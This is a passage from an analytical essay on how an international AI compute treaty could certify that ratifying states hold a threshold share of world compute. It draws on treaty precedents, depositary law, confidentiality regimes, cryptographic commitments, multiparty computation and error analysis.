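The total exceeded the threshold by 24 per cent, which left room for reporting errors. But every state had to report, even landlocked Slovakia, which received no cargo, because only the required twelve states had joined and any that missed its report would have stopped counting. Losing either of the two largest importers would also have put the total below the threshold, at 38.0 million tonnes without the Netherlands or 39.8 million without Belgium. The same states also received 421 million tonnes of oil, which the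 convention puts in a separate account and does not count towards the 40 million.

The IMO issued its finding on 1 June, three days after the last report. It could act this quickly because the condition is met once the Secretary-General "has received information" showing at least 40 million tonnes. He had to add up the reports, and the circular mentions no audit of them. The wording also makes the finding hard to overturn, since the Secretary-General would still have received Belgium's report even if it contained a mistake. States accepted this partly because companies that receive hazardous cargo pay into the compensation fund after an accident, so a state that inflated its figure could raise its own importers' bills. The treaty will enter into force on 29 November 2027, which gives states 18 months to prepare.

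The HNS threshold is a fixed quantity rather than a share of world trade, so nobody had to ask China or the United States about their cargo. In the compute formula, the certifier needed R but not N. A fixed quantity would remove the hardest part of a compute count, but it becomes outdated quickly when stocks are growing. A requirement of 12 million H100e would have been 60 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, but less than 24 per cent by late 2026, with more than 50 million H100e in the world. Drafters could make the quantity rise each year on a published schedule, but they would have to guess future growth.

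The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) also uses a fixed quantity, and its measure is close to compute because it counts capacity. For the convention to enter into force, at least five states with a combined 400,000 units of reactor capacity had to join. One unit is one megawatt of thermal power, counted at the maximum level licensed by the national authorities. A large reactor has about 3,000 units, so the threshold equals about 130 large reactors.

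The convention settles several questions that would also arise for chips. A reactor counts for the state where it stands. It counts, whether or not it is running, from when operators first load fuel until they have permanently removed the fuel and stored it safely. Japan's acceptance on 15 January 2015 put the total over 400,000, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Enters into Force* (2015). All of Japan's power reactors were then idle after the Fukushima accident, but they still counted. The convention entered into force three months later. The other members were Argentina, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

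Each state submits a list of its reactors with its instrument of ratification. The depositary, the head of the IAEA, passes the list on to the other parties, which have three months to object. If the states concerned cannot agree within six months of a request for talks, any of them can take the matter to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one has opted out of those procedures. As with HNS cargo, reporting a higher figure can cost a state money, because each unit of reactor capacity adds 300 Special Drawing Rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, to what the state may have to contribute after an accident.

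Those rules were designed for calculating payments and are less helpful for entry into force. The waiting period after the last necessary ratification is 90 days, about as long as the period for objections. A party could therefore object just as the convention was taking effect, and the text does not provide for a new count if the objection succeeds. A compute treaty could borrow the list and the right to object, but the period for objections would have to end before the certifier made a finding.

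The 2009 Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling has the most complicated formula. It required ratification by 15 states that together had 40 per cent of world merchant tonnage. Those states also needed enough shipbreaking capacity for their fleets. The tonnage each state recycled in its busiest year of the previous ten had to add up to at least 3 per cent of their combined merchant tonnage.

Under this last condition, a new ratification can delay the treaty's entry into force. If ratifiers have 500 million gross tons of shipping, they need 15 million tons of recycling a year. If another state with 200 million tons of ships and no recycling yards joins, they need 21 million. Bangladesh, which has large recycling yards, and Liberia, which has a large fleet, together fulfilled the remaining conditions in June 2023, and the convention took effect two years later.

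### The cases compared

| Treaty | Source of figures | Who checked them | Who announces the result | Known errors | Delay caused by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | National reports, in a table from 1997 | Secretariat compiled them | UN Secretary-General | Ukraine and others missing | None |
| Paris Agreement | National reports, in a table from 2015 | Secretariat compiled them | UN Secretary-General | Old data, implausible entries, five gaps | None |
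| Test-ban treaty | IAEA lists of reactors | No count needed | UN Secretary-General | None known | None, but not in force |
| Ballast water | Commercial database | The same company, at the IMO's request | IMO Secretary-General | About 0.7 points | Over a month |
| HNS | Ratifiers' cargo reports | IMO added them up | IMO Secretary-General | None known | Weeks, for missing reports |
| Nuclear compensation | Ratifiers' lists of reactors | Other parties may object | IAEA Director General | None known | None known |
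| Ship recycling | Tonnage and recycling records | IMO | IMO Secretary-General | None known | None known |

The Paris table caused no delay, even though its data are probably the worst in this comparison, because states had agreed to use its figures, accurate or not, before anyone ratified. The ballast water figures were much better, but without such an agreement they delayed the answer for weeks. The last three rows have no known errors, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, since no outsider seems to have tested those figures as thoroughly as IHS tested its own.

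### What a depositary may decide

Articles 76 to 78 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) set the general rules for depositaries, which apply unless a treaty sets its own. Article 76 obliges the depositary to act impartially, even during a disagreement with a state. Article 77 lists the depositary's tasks, which include examining whether an instrument is "in due and proper form" and telling states when the required number of instruments has arrived. The list does not mention shares of tonnage, emissions or anything else, although a treaty may add further tasks.

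An earlier draft by the International Law Commission (1966), the UN body that prepares such texts, would have had the depositary examine whether an instrument was "in conformity with the provisions of the treaty". A depositary might then have questioned a compute declaration that broke the treaty's counting rules. Under the final wording, it can probably check only that the declaration is there and that the right official has signed it.

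UN Secretaries-General have checked shares and quantities when a treaty's entry into force depended on them. A 1984 protocol on funding the monitoring of air pollution in Europe could enter into force only after 19 members from within the monitoring area had joined, and their combined contributions had to exceed 40 per cent of the UN budget. According to the United Nations summary, Canada and the United States did not count because they were outside the area. Switzerland counted, although it was not yet a UN member, because it paid contributions as an observer.

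That calculation used the UN's own budget figures. When the data belonged to someone else, the Secretary-General asked for confirmation first. The treaty that created the IMO needed 21 members to enter into force, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. The Secretary-General sent his tonnage data to the chairman of the committee preparing the new organisation, and announced entry into force only after the chairman confirmed that the data were accurate. The Secretary-General also waited for confirmation before announcing that the Montreal Protocol had met its two-thirds condition.

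If a compute treaty creates its own agency, that agency could not count chips before the treaty enters into force. The IMO example suggests that a preparatory committee set up by the signatory states could count them instead and report to the depositary.

Such a committee would need some legal basis before the treaty bound anyone. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention helps by giving effect to a treaty's rules on entry into force and the depositary's functions as soon as negotiators adopt the text, so drafters could write in a certification procedure that applies straight away. Article 24 might not oblige a state to admit inspectors, which is a reason to tie access to ratification, as the HNS protocol does with cargo reports.

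### When a state disputes the count

Suppose world compute is 20 million H100e and the depositary finds that ratifiers have 60.4 per cent, just over a 60 per cent threshold. A state that has signed but not ratified objects that its stock is 300,000 H100e larger than the depositary assumed. If it is right, the ratifiers' share is 59.5 per cent. Article 77 requires the depositary to bring such a disagreement to the attention of the signatories and the states that have ratified, or of the competent body of the international organisation concerned. It does not specify how to resolve the disagreement, or whether the treaty is in force in the meantime.

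The nearest precedent is a 1930 protocol on statelessness, which needed only ten instruments to enter into force. On 25 May 1973 Fiji deposited what looked like the tenth, and the Secretary-General notified states that the protocol would enter into force. But China had deposited one of the other nine in 1935, under a government that the Communists later overthrew. The government in Beijing replied that it considered that ratification void. The UN then concluded that the conditions for entry into force had never been met, and the Secretary-General sent a second notice reversing the first.

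So a depositary's announcement is not necessarily final. The reversal did little harm in 1973, because the protocol had not yet taken effect and one missing instrument was easy to verify. With compute, evidence against an announcement might emerge years later, after states had changed their laws and opened their data centres. The treaty could prevent a late reversal by stating that a finding stands once a short period for objections has passed, even if later data contradict it.

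According to the United Nations summary, a state that withdraws its instrument before a treaty's conditions are met no longer counts toward them, while a withdrawal after that date does not delay entry into force. This rule is simple to apply when the last instrument completes the conditions on the day it arrives. But if verification takes four months, a state might withdraw in the third month and then learn that the threshold had already been reached on the day of the last ratification. The IMO would have dated the ballast water convention this way. The HNS protocol avoids the problem because its conditions are met when the information arrives. A compute treaty could use the date of the certifier's finding. States could then withdraw during the count, but they would know that the conditions had not yet been met.

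The ratifiers' share could also fall below the threshold after entry into force, for instance if countries outside the treaty bought more chips. Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, which keeps a rule from the International Law Commission's draft, provides that a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. This rule refers to the number of parties, so drafters who want it to cover a share of compute should say so explicitly.

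Courts and arbitrators would be slow to settle a disputed count. Under the nuclear compensation convention, states must allow six months for talks before they can demand arbitration, and choosing the arbitrators can take another six months. At the recent rate of growth, world compute would more than double before the first hearing. The arbitrators would have to decide how much compute existed on a fixed date, using records that might by then be incomplete.

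Some treaties avoid the courts by leaving the final decision to the ratifying states. The constitution of the UN Industrial Development Organization was to enter into force once at least 80 states that had ratified it told the depositary, after consulting one another, that they agreed it should. The statutes of an international centre for genetic engineering required 24 states to satisfy themselves first that the centre would have enough money. Under a clause like this, a compute estimate could inform the ratifiers' decision without being precise enough to settle it alone. But each state whose agreement was needed would get a second chance to refuse, which it could use to bargain, as Russia did over Kyoto.

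## Keeping national figures secret while certifying the total

Anyone can check the Kyoto and Paris counts by adding up a published table. Some governments might refuse to appear in a similar table of AI compute, and more would refuse to publish the lists of sites behind their figures.

States have most reason to hide where their chips are and how many their armed forces use. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes the same worry in talks about North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wants a complete declaration at the start, but that declaration would also be a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Companies worry more about competitors. Rivals who knew a cloud company's capacity and customers would know how much it can sell and whom to approach.

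Much of this information is already public, at least roughly, through China's quarterly totals and Epoch AI's estimates for owners and large sites. The remaining secrets are mostly exact figures, small or military sites, and the names of tenants.

### How a published total reveals a member's figure

Suppose the certifier keeps every state's figure secret and publishes only the ratifiers' total, measured on a single reference date when the world had 20 million H100e.

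| Announcement | New ratifiers | Published total (H100e) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | | 9.4 million | |
| June | State A | 10.2 million | 0.8 million |
| September | States B and C | 11.0 million | 0.8 million |

Anyone can subtract the March total from the June total and learn that A has 800,000 H100e. The September increase gives outsiders only the sum for B and C, but if B has 500,000, its officials can work out that C has 300,000. Rounding would help a little. If the certifier published only whole percentages, the share would rise from 47 to 51 per cent, and A's stock could be between 600,000 and 1 million.

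Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance for British officials, gives the example of one table for people aged 15 to 19 and another for those aged 15 to 18. Subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for 19-year-olds.

A single total can also reveal a member's figure if that member accounts for most of it. Suppose the United States has 14.4 million H100e, Britain 600,000 and a third ratifier 400,000. The certifier publishes the total of 15.4 million. British officials subtract their own 600,000 and learn that the United States has at most 14.8 million, which is within 3 per cent of the true figure.

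Statistical offices have rules to prevent this. Under the dominance rule, as the American Statistical Association defines it, a total is sensitive if n or fewer contributors supply k per cent or more of it. The research service of the US Department of Agriculture used n = 1 and k = 60, according to *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994). The service also required at least three contributors, and it could publish a total that one contributor dominated only with that contributor's written permission.

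No total that includes the United States could pass this test at present. If the country has 72 per cent of world compute, it has at least 72 per cent of the compute of any group of ratifiers it belongs to. The certifier would need American permission to publish R, the ratifiers' total, and would otherwise have to keep it secret.

National totals can expose companies in the same way. If one company runs a country's only large AI data centre, the national figure is roughly that company's capacity there. British law bars the statistics office from publishing a table that would disclose information about an individual business, unless the business agrees in writing.

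### What yes-or-no answers reveal

The certifier could publish no numbers and announce only whether the ratifiers have reached the threshold. If the threshold is 60 per cent and the world total is 20 million H100e, the ratifiers need 12 million. Suppose everyone knows that the ratifiers other than State D have 11 million.

| Event | Certifier's answer | What outsiders learn about D |
|---|---|---|
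| D ratifies | Not reached | Less than 1 million |
| A state known to have 300,000 ratifies | Not reached | Less than 700,000 |
| A state known to have 200,000 ratifies | Reached | At least 500,000 |

Three answers have placed D's stock between 500,000 and 700,000, about as precisely as many outside estimates could.

Someone who could choose the questions would learn much more, because each answer can halve the remaining range. If D's stock could be anything up to 1,024,000 H100e, one well-chosen question narrows the range to 512,000, five narrow it to 32,000 and ten to 1,000. A treaty body would not take questions from the public, but a few small states with well-known stocks could test the total by joining and leaving in different combinations. They could do this because states can withdraw an instrument of ratification before the treaty's conditions are met.

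If the certifier stayed silent until the ratifiers reached the threshold, everyone would understand the silence as a "no", so the problem would remain. The certifier could instead run the count only on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year. That would limit the number of answers but could delay the treaty's entry into force by up to six months.

### How treaty bodies protect confidential data

The simplest solution is to let a small staff see all the figures and forbid them to disclose them. An accounting firm handled the CFC manufacturers' data this way, and US law already restricts the release of chip export licences. Several treaty bodies have more elaborate confidentiality rules.

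The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects both chemical plants and military sites, so it handles commercial and military secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, it may request only the minimum information it needs. Information is confidential if the state it concerns says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could do damage. Staff see it only if their work requires it, and where possible in a form that does not identify the plant. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW notifies a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see its confidential information.

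If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate promptly, and can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission hears disputes between a state and the organisation, but the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff.

For compute, these rules would need one large change, which is to keep members' declarations secret from one another. That is much harder to agree on than secrecy from the public. The annex requires the OPCW to share declarations routinely among members, so that each can be confident that the others comply. If a compute treaty copied this, China and the United States would receive each other's site lists.

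Confidential reports can leak when many members can read them, as happened at the IAEA, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the model for the IAEA's inspection agreements, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect confidential information. In December 2020 Reuters nevertheless obtained a confidential IAEA report on Iran's plans for more centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, described the leak in *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020).

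Iran complained two months later, in a letter circulated as the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). It said that since at least 2005, Western media had been publishing such reports before the agency's board met. According to the letter, more than 1,000 people could open the reports on the agency's website for member states, including some who had left their countries' missions but kept active accounts. Iran also objected that the reports gave quantities of nuclear material in grams, when the agreed rules allowed the agency to publish only summaries. It accused a former senior official of breaking his duty of secrecy and asked for a commission like the OPCW's.

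The letter gives only Iran's side, and Iran has an interest in less detailed reports about its nuclear programme. In September 2026 Iran went further and claimed that leaked information had helped saboteurs attack its nuclear sites (IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026)). The claim is hard to assess, since an attacker could have learned about the same sites from its own spies. But the suspicion alone might deter a government from handing over the addresses of its data centres.

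The climate regime leaves more control with the state. Under the UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information* (2003), a state could ask the secretariat to combine sensitive figures into larger totals before reviewers saw them. The state had to submit confidential data separately and on paper, and the secretariat kept them locked away. The UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025), written for reviews under the Paris Agreement, lets a state combine such figures itself to protect business or military information. Reviewers may ask to see the details, but the state does not have to provide them. The secretariat logs each confidential item it receives, and a reviewer who breaks the rules loses access to further information from that state.

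Voluntary access would be too weak for a compute count, because a state could report one figure for all its military sites, refuse to explain it, and still have it included in the ratifiers' total.

All three regimes allow some data to stay in the country. The OPCW can keep sensitive plans locked up at the plant they describe. Iran's agreement with the IAEA lets inspectors examine particularly sensitive designs inside Iran, and climate reviewers visiting a country can read confidential data under its supervision. A compute certifier could do the same with serial numbers and addresses. Its staff would read them on a computer in the state's custody and take away only the national total. They would still have to trust that the state did not change the file between visits.

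### Committing to a figure without showing it

A cryptographic commitment can show whether someone has changed the file. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text or to find two texts with the same string. A state commits to its compute in four steps:

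1. It writes down its figure, say 800,000 H100e, followed by a long random number.
2. It calculates the hash of the two together.
3. It publishes the hash and keeps the figure and the random number secret.
4. When the time comes, it reveals both, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

Without the random number, the method would not keep a country's figure secret, because an ordinary computer could hash every whole number up to 20 million within minutes and find the one that matches.

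Arms-control researchers have worked on this idea for decades. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) credits the American physicist Richard Garwin with proposing in 1990 that commitments be used to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. Glaser and Philippe applied the idea to warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), because most states were reluctant to declare how many they had.

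Their later scheme with Felten, an escrow for whole declarations, lets a state reveal one site at a time. Suppose a state has four sites. It makes a separate commitment for each, producing four hashes. It then hashes the first two together and the last two together, and hashes those two results into one string, called the root. The state publishes only the root. To prove later that site 4 was on the list, it shows the entry for site 4, the hash for site 3 and the joint hash for sites 1 and 2. An inspector can recalculate the root from these without learning anything about the other sites.

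For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over the map, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or a little over a mile at most. Each point has its own commitment, either to the details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. The country probably has 100 to 200 relevant sites, but the root doesn't reveal even their number. Its diplomats could bring the whole declaration to the first meeting as one string on a piece of paper.

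The grid also lets the other side test whether the list is complete. If American analysts suspect a site, they name its coordinates, and North Korea must show whether it declared anything there. If it did, inspectors can visit later; otherwise, a special inspection follows at once. This possibility gives states a reason to declare everything from the start.

The same grid over the mainland United States would have about 5.2 million points, which is still manageable because proving what the state declared at one point would take only 23 hashes. The entry for each data centre could have two layers, as in the North Korean scheme. The outer layer would give the location and owner. The inner layer would give the chip models and quantities, and the state would open it only before an inspection.

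The escrow depends on the hash function staying secure. Researchers have broken older hash functions, including SHA-1, for which they produced two documents with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as at least one of them does. Each government could then contribute a function it trusts.

A commitment would also help if states disputed the count in court years later, because they could open the entries fixed on the reference date instead of reconstructing them from old invoices.

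### Adding up secret figures

Commitments fix each state's figure but do not add the figures up. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. Suppose states A, B and C have 30, 12 and 5 units of compute, where a unit is 100,000 H100e. Each state splits its figure into three random-looking shares, chosen so that the last two digits of their sum give the figure. State A, for example, splits 30 into 71, 48 and 11, which add up to 130.

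| | Secret figure | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30 | 71 | 48 | 11 |
| State B | 12 | 25 | 90 | 97 |
| State C | 5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Sum (last two digits) | 47 | 60 | 41 | 46 |

Each state keeps one of its shares and sends one to each of the other two states. It then adds up the shares it holds and announces the last two digits of the sum. The announced numbers, 60, 41 and 46, add up to 147, and the last two digits give the total of 47 units, or 4.7 million H100e. State A has received only 25 from B and 64 from C, and it can learn nothing about their stocks from those shares. A real system works the same way with much larger numbers.

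The calculation is secure, but its result can reveal national figures. State A knows the total and its own figure of 30, so it knows that B and C have 17 between them. If A and B share their figures, they can work out C's exactly.

Multiparty computation can also compare numbers, which takes more work than adding them but avoids revealing the total. The ratifiers reach a threshold T when

R ≥ T × N / (1 − T)

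where N is the outsiders' compute, which the certifier would have to estimate anyway. If N is 3 million and T is 60 per cent, the ratifiers need 4.5 million. The three states could run a calculation whose only output is that they have enough. They would then face only the smaller problem of what yes-or-no answers reveal.

Boston has used multiparty computation to study pay. Then-mayor Thomas Menino wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's wages, but employers would not hand their payrolls to a third party. The computer scientist Azer Bestavros and his colleagues developed a program that lets companies mask their pay totals before submitting them (Boston University, *Calculating Gender Pay Equity*). The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the survey, sees only the combined result. One round covered 156,000 employees, or 14 per cent of the area's workforce (Boston University,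 *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*). The 2023 survey showed the first measured progress since 2016, with the gap narrowing from 30 cents to 21 (Wojtanik, 2023, *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*). Massachusetts now uses the technology for pay reports that employers must file by law (Boston University, *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*).

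So the method works outside the laboratory, but the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, still finds relatively few case studies of it (*PETs in Practice*). A compute count would also be harder to protect than the wage survey. It would have fewer participants, which makes it easier to infer one country's figure by subtracting known figures from the total, and the participants' intelligence services would have good reason to attack the software.

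### Correct sums of false figures

Multiparty computation guarantees at most that the total is correct for the figures entered. If a state with 800,000 H100e enters 1.6 million, the total will include the false figure. The Boston system has the same weakness. Employers submit their data anonymously, so the council can't compare a company's entry with its payroll.

A state could also commit to one figure and enter another. A type of commitment named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen can prevent this. The commitment to a figure x with a random number r is

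g^x × h^r (mod p)

where g, h and p are large public numbers that the treaty body has chosen so that nobody knows how g and h are related. Multiplying two commitments adds the figures inside them, because g^x × g^y = g^(x + y), and the random numbers add up in the same way. If the states publish the sum of their figures and the sum of their random numbers, anyone can check both against the product of all the commitments. If they want to keep the total secret too, they need a further kind of proof, which shows that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing the numbers.

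That shows the sum matches the commitments. Inspectors still have to check that the commitments match real chips, which they can do with a random sample. Suppose the state that declares 1.6 million H100e has committed to a list of sites and numbered every H100e on it from 1 to 1.6 million. After the commitment is public, a random draw picks five numbers. The state opens the entries for the sites where those five H100e are supposed to be, and inspectors count the chips there.

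If half the declared compute does not exist, each draw has at least an even chance of leading to a site with missing chips, and five draws have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one such site. Smaller lies take more draws to detect. If ratifiers have 5.8 million H100e but declare 6.3 million, 8 per cent of the declared total does not exist, and 30 draws would have a 92 per cent chance of finding a discrepancy.

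The state must commit to its list before learning which sites the inspectors will visit, because otherwise it could write the list to match those sites. If the state chose the sites, it would open only those it had declared accurately. Philippe and colleagues recognise that North Korea might want to choose the order of inspections, though random selection would give the United States more confidence. All the visits should happen at about the same time, so that the state cannot move chips from one site to the next.

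The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) proposes a similar sequence for missile silos. A state would commit to a protected declaration, a public random number generator would select silos, and satellites would photograph them to show that they were empty. The state could do this without a treaty partner. In principle, a country outside a compute treaty could volunteer for such checks to prove that it was not exaggerating its stock, but it would have to let people into the buildings because satellites cannot count the chips inside.

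Drawing individual H100e instead of sites helps protect secrecy, because most draws land on the largest data centres, which analysts have usually found already, and few land on small military ones.

### Would anyone trust a secret count?

The main objection to keeping national figures secret is that outsiders can't check the total. Published figures let them find mistakes, such as Sierra Leone's entry in the Paris table or the gap between China's national and provincial carbon figures. If those figures had been secret, the errors might have gone unnoticed. The objection applies to confidentiality rules as much as to cryptography, but with cryptography, few of the ministers and judges who would have to rely on the result could also follow the proof.

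A bare "yes" also doesn't show how close the count was. In the ballast water case, a tiny apparent margin disappeared after a full check. A compute certifier could also answer a second question, such as whether the ratifiers are at least 3 points above the threshold. That would reveal slightly more about the members' stocks, but everyone would know whether a modest error could change the outcome.

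For national totals, the objection to secrecy seems stronger than the case for it. Outsiders know most large totals roughly, and the American total would be almost impossible to hide in any sum that included it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol similarly distinguished between national totals and figures for individual chemicals. The case for secrecy is stronger for site lists, because publishing them could put buildings and people at risk, and an inspector can check a sample without making the list public.

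A state that wants to hide its total could also declare only part of it. Understating R lowers the ratifiers' share, so an incomplete declaration can delay the treaty but cannot bring it into force too early. With a 60 per cent threshold and outsiders holding 5.6 million H100e, the United States would need to prove 8.4 million of its 14.4 million. It could do that with commercial data centres, many of them already in public databases, and leave its military sites off the list. A group of ratifiers close to the threshold could not do this, because it would need to count nearly every chip.

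## Who could certify a compute threshold, with a worked count

No certifier will have exact figures for countries outside the treaty, so it has to know how large an error in its figures would change its decision on whether the threshold is met. Suppose world compute is 100 units, and the certifier records 72 of them in the states that have ratified (the coalition) and 28 everywhere else. Epoch AI also estimates the American share at 72 per cent, but the coalition here could be any group of states.

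With a threshold of 60 per cent, the coalition would still qualify if outsiders had as many as 48 units, since 72 is 60 per cent of 120. Their compute would have to be 71 per cent larger than recorded to reverse the finding. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the limit is 30.9 units, and an error of about 10 per cent is enough. For any measured share S and threshold T, the outsiders' true compute can be up to

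S × (1 − T) / (T × (1 − S))

times the recorded figure before the coalition falls short.

If China stayed outside the treaty, an undercount of its compute could be enough to overturn a finding that the threshold had been met. Suppose China is counted at 10 of the 28 units outside the treaty and every other figure is right. Its true total would have to be 30 units to overturn the finding at a 60 per cent threshold, but only 12.9 units at 70 per cent, which is within the range of existing estimates.

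### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

| What is wrong with the records | True coalition | True outsiders | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 28 | 72.0% |
| Everyone has 25% more than recorded | 90 | 35 | 72.0% |
| Only the coalition has 25% more | 90 | 28 | 76.3% |
| Only the outsiders have 25% more | 72 | 35 | 67.3% |
| 3 of the coalition's units do not exist | 69 | 28 | 71.1% |
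| The certifier missed 3 units outside | 72 | 31 | 69.9% |
| 3 of the coalition's units are really outside | 69 | 31 | 69.0% |

An error that changes every state's count by the same proportion cancels out of the coalition's share, but an error on only one side does not. In this count, adding a missed unit outside the coalition lowers the share by more than twice as much as removing a non-existent unit inside it. Moving a unit that was wrongly counted inside the coalition lowers the share most, by a full percentage point, because it changes both sides of the count.

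Few real errors affect every country's count. Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon's chips, which are mostly American-owned. In its data set notes, it calls its intervals for Huawei "relatively unprincipled" and warns readers not to take them too literally. If the United States ratified and China did not, an error about Amazon would mainly affect the coalition's figure, while an error about Huawei would affect the figure for countries outside it, where each missed unit matters more.

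The choice of unit can also favour one side. A new index from Epoch AI rates chips on memory and communication as well as speed. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A country whose chips are mostly new would probably hold a larger share of the world total if the treaty used such an index.

Smuggling is the obvious source of misplaced chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute was about 3 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025, with an interval of about 1.5 to 8 per cent. If the records credited all of it to the coalition while the chips were in China, outside the treaty, the coalition's true share would be 69 per cent instead of 72. Across the interval, it would be between 64 and 70.5 per cent. The coalition would therefore stay above 60 per cent even in the worst case, but it would fall below 70 per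 cent if more than 2 units were in the wrong place.

That calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Many of the chips seem to have passed through Malaysia or Singapore, which might also be outside the coalition. If China had ratified and Malaysia had not, the correction would raise the coalition's share. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e is also little more than 1 per cent of today's much larger stock, though smuggling has presumably continued.

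### Old figures and mixed dates

The world stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and has since grown 2.6-fold in a year. A year-old count can still give accurate shares only if all its figures are the same age and both sides have grown at the same pace.

| Age of the figures | Growth since then | True share today |
|---|---|---|
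| Both a year old | 2.6-fold on both sides | 72% |
| Both a year old | Coalition 2.6-fold, outsiders 3-fold | 69% |
| Only the outsiders' figure a year old | Outsiders 2.6-fold | 50% |
| Only the coalition's figure a year old | Coalition 2.6-fold | 87% |

The third row shows the likely mistake, because ratifying states would submit fresh declarations while analysts relied on old sales data for everyone else. At 2.6-fold growth, the 70 per cent finding would be overturned if the outsiders' figure were only 37 days older than the coalition's, and the 60 per cent finding if it were nearly seven months older.

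The effect is similar if the coalition declares only running chips while the certifier takes the outsiders' figure from sales. By Epoch AI's estimate, the running stock at the end of 2025 was a fifth smaller than the total sold if installation takes one quarter, and two-fifths smaller if it takes two. With a one-quarter delay, the coalition's 72 units fall to 57.6 and its share to 67 per cent. With a two-quarter delay, its share is 61 per cent, barely enough for the lower threshold. The delay also varies by company and over time. CoreWeave reported a delay of about three months in May 2025, but by the end of that year it reported installation "within weeks".

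### Which rule should turn an estimate into a finding?

This case assumes that the coalition has proved its 72 units and that the 90 per cent interval for the outsiders runs from about 19 to 42 units. That is a factor of 1.5 either way, which Epoch AI gives as typical of its own intervals for chip sales. If the outsiders have 42 units, the coalition's share is 63 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true share has about a 1 in 70 chance of being below 60 per cent and a 35 per cent chance of being below 70 per cent.

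| Rule | Threshold of 60% | Threshold of 70% | Measured share needed to pass | Chance of a false finding for a coalition that only just passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Met | Met | 60% or 70% | 50% |
| Best estimate plus a 5-point margin | Met | Not met | 65% or 75% | 15–19% |
| Lower end of the interval | Met | Not met | 69% or 78% | 5% |

The lower-end rule best protects states from being bound too early, but it lets outsiders block the treaty by hiding data. If secrecy widened the interval from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 2, the lower end would fall from 63 to 56 per cent. The coalition would then fail the 60 per cent test even though nobody had bought or moved a chip. The rule also makes entry into force depend on the width of an interval, which for Huawei is close to guesswork.

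A fixed margin is harder to manipulate, but on its own it only raises the threshold. It is more useful as a trigger for extra checking. The certifier would announce a finding if the share was 65 per cent or more, order a full verification if it was between 60 and 65, and wait if it was below 60. The IMO improvised something similar when the ballast water count came out close.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A small error would do little practical harm, because a treaty that covers 69 per cent of world compute restrains almost as much as one that covers 70, and negotiators will have chosen 70 partly because it is a round number. It would still give a legal grievance to any state that ratified relying on the threshold. A large error could leave members restrained while half the world's compute remained unrestrained.

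Drafters could address that grievance by making the certifier's finding final, and they could combine this with any of the three rules. Without such a provision, a state might invoke Article 48 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which lets a state escape its consent if it was mistaken about a fact that formed an essential basis for that consent. But the state must have assumed the fact when the treaty was concluded, and a share measured years later may not qualify. The article also doesn't help a state that had notice of a possible error, and a certifier that published its interval along with its finding would have given that notice.

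Under Article 49, a state can invoke another negotiating state's fraud if the fraud induced it to conclude the treaty, and a deliberately false declaration might count. The finality clause should probably leave an exception for fraud, with a short time limit. The Convention's conciliation procedure allows about four months to appoint the conciliators and another twelve for their report, which is not binding. World compute would grow about 3.6-fold in those sixteen months at the recent rate.

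### Five possible certifiers

The UN Secretary-General would be the least controversial choice. He is already the depositary of more than 500 treaties, and he can add up the figures in a table on the day an instrument arrives. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) gives an example with the same threshold, the terms of reference of the International Jute Study Group, which required acceptance by participants with 60 per cent of the jute trade, as listed in an annex.

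But someone other than the Secretary-General would have to compile the table. The same handbook says that his work as depositary should not include administrative duties, and that he discourages negotiators from adding tasks inconsistent with the role. He has also repeatedly declined to decide whether a disputed territory is a state, and follows the General Assembly's practice instead. The drafters would therefore have to decide whether to give Taiwan its own entry in the table or add a note saying whose entry includes its chips.

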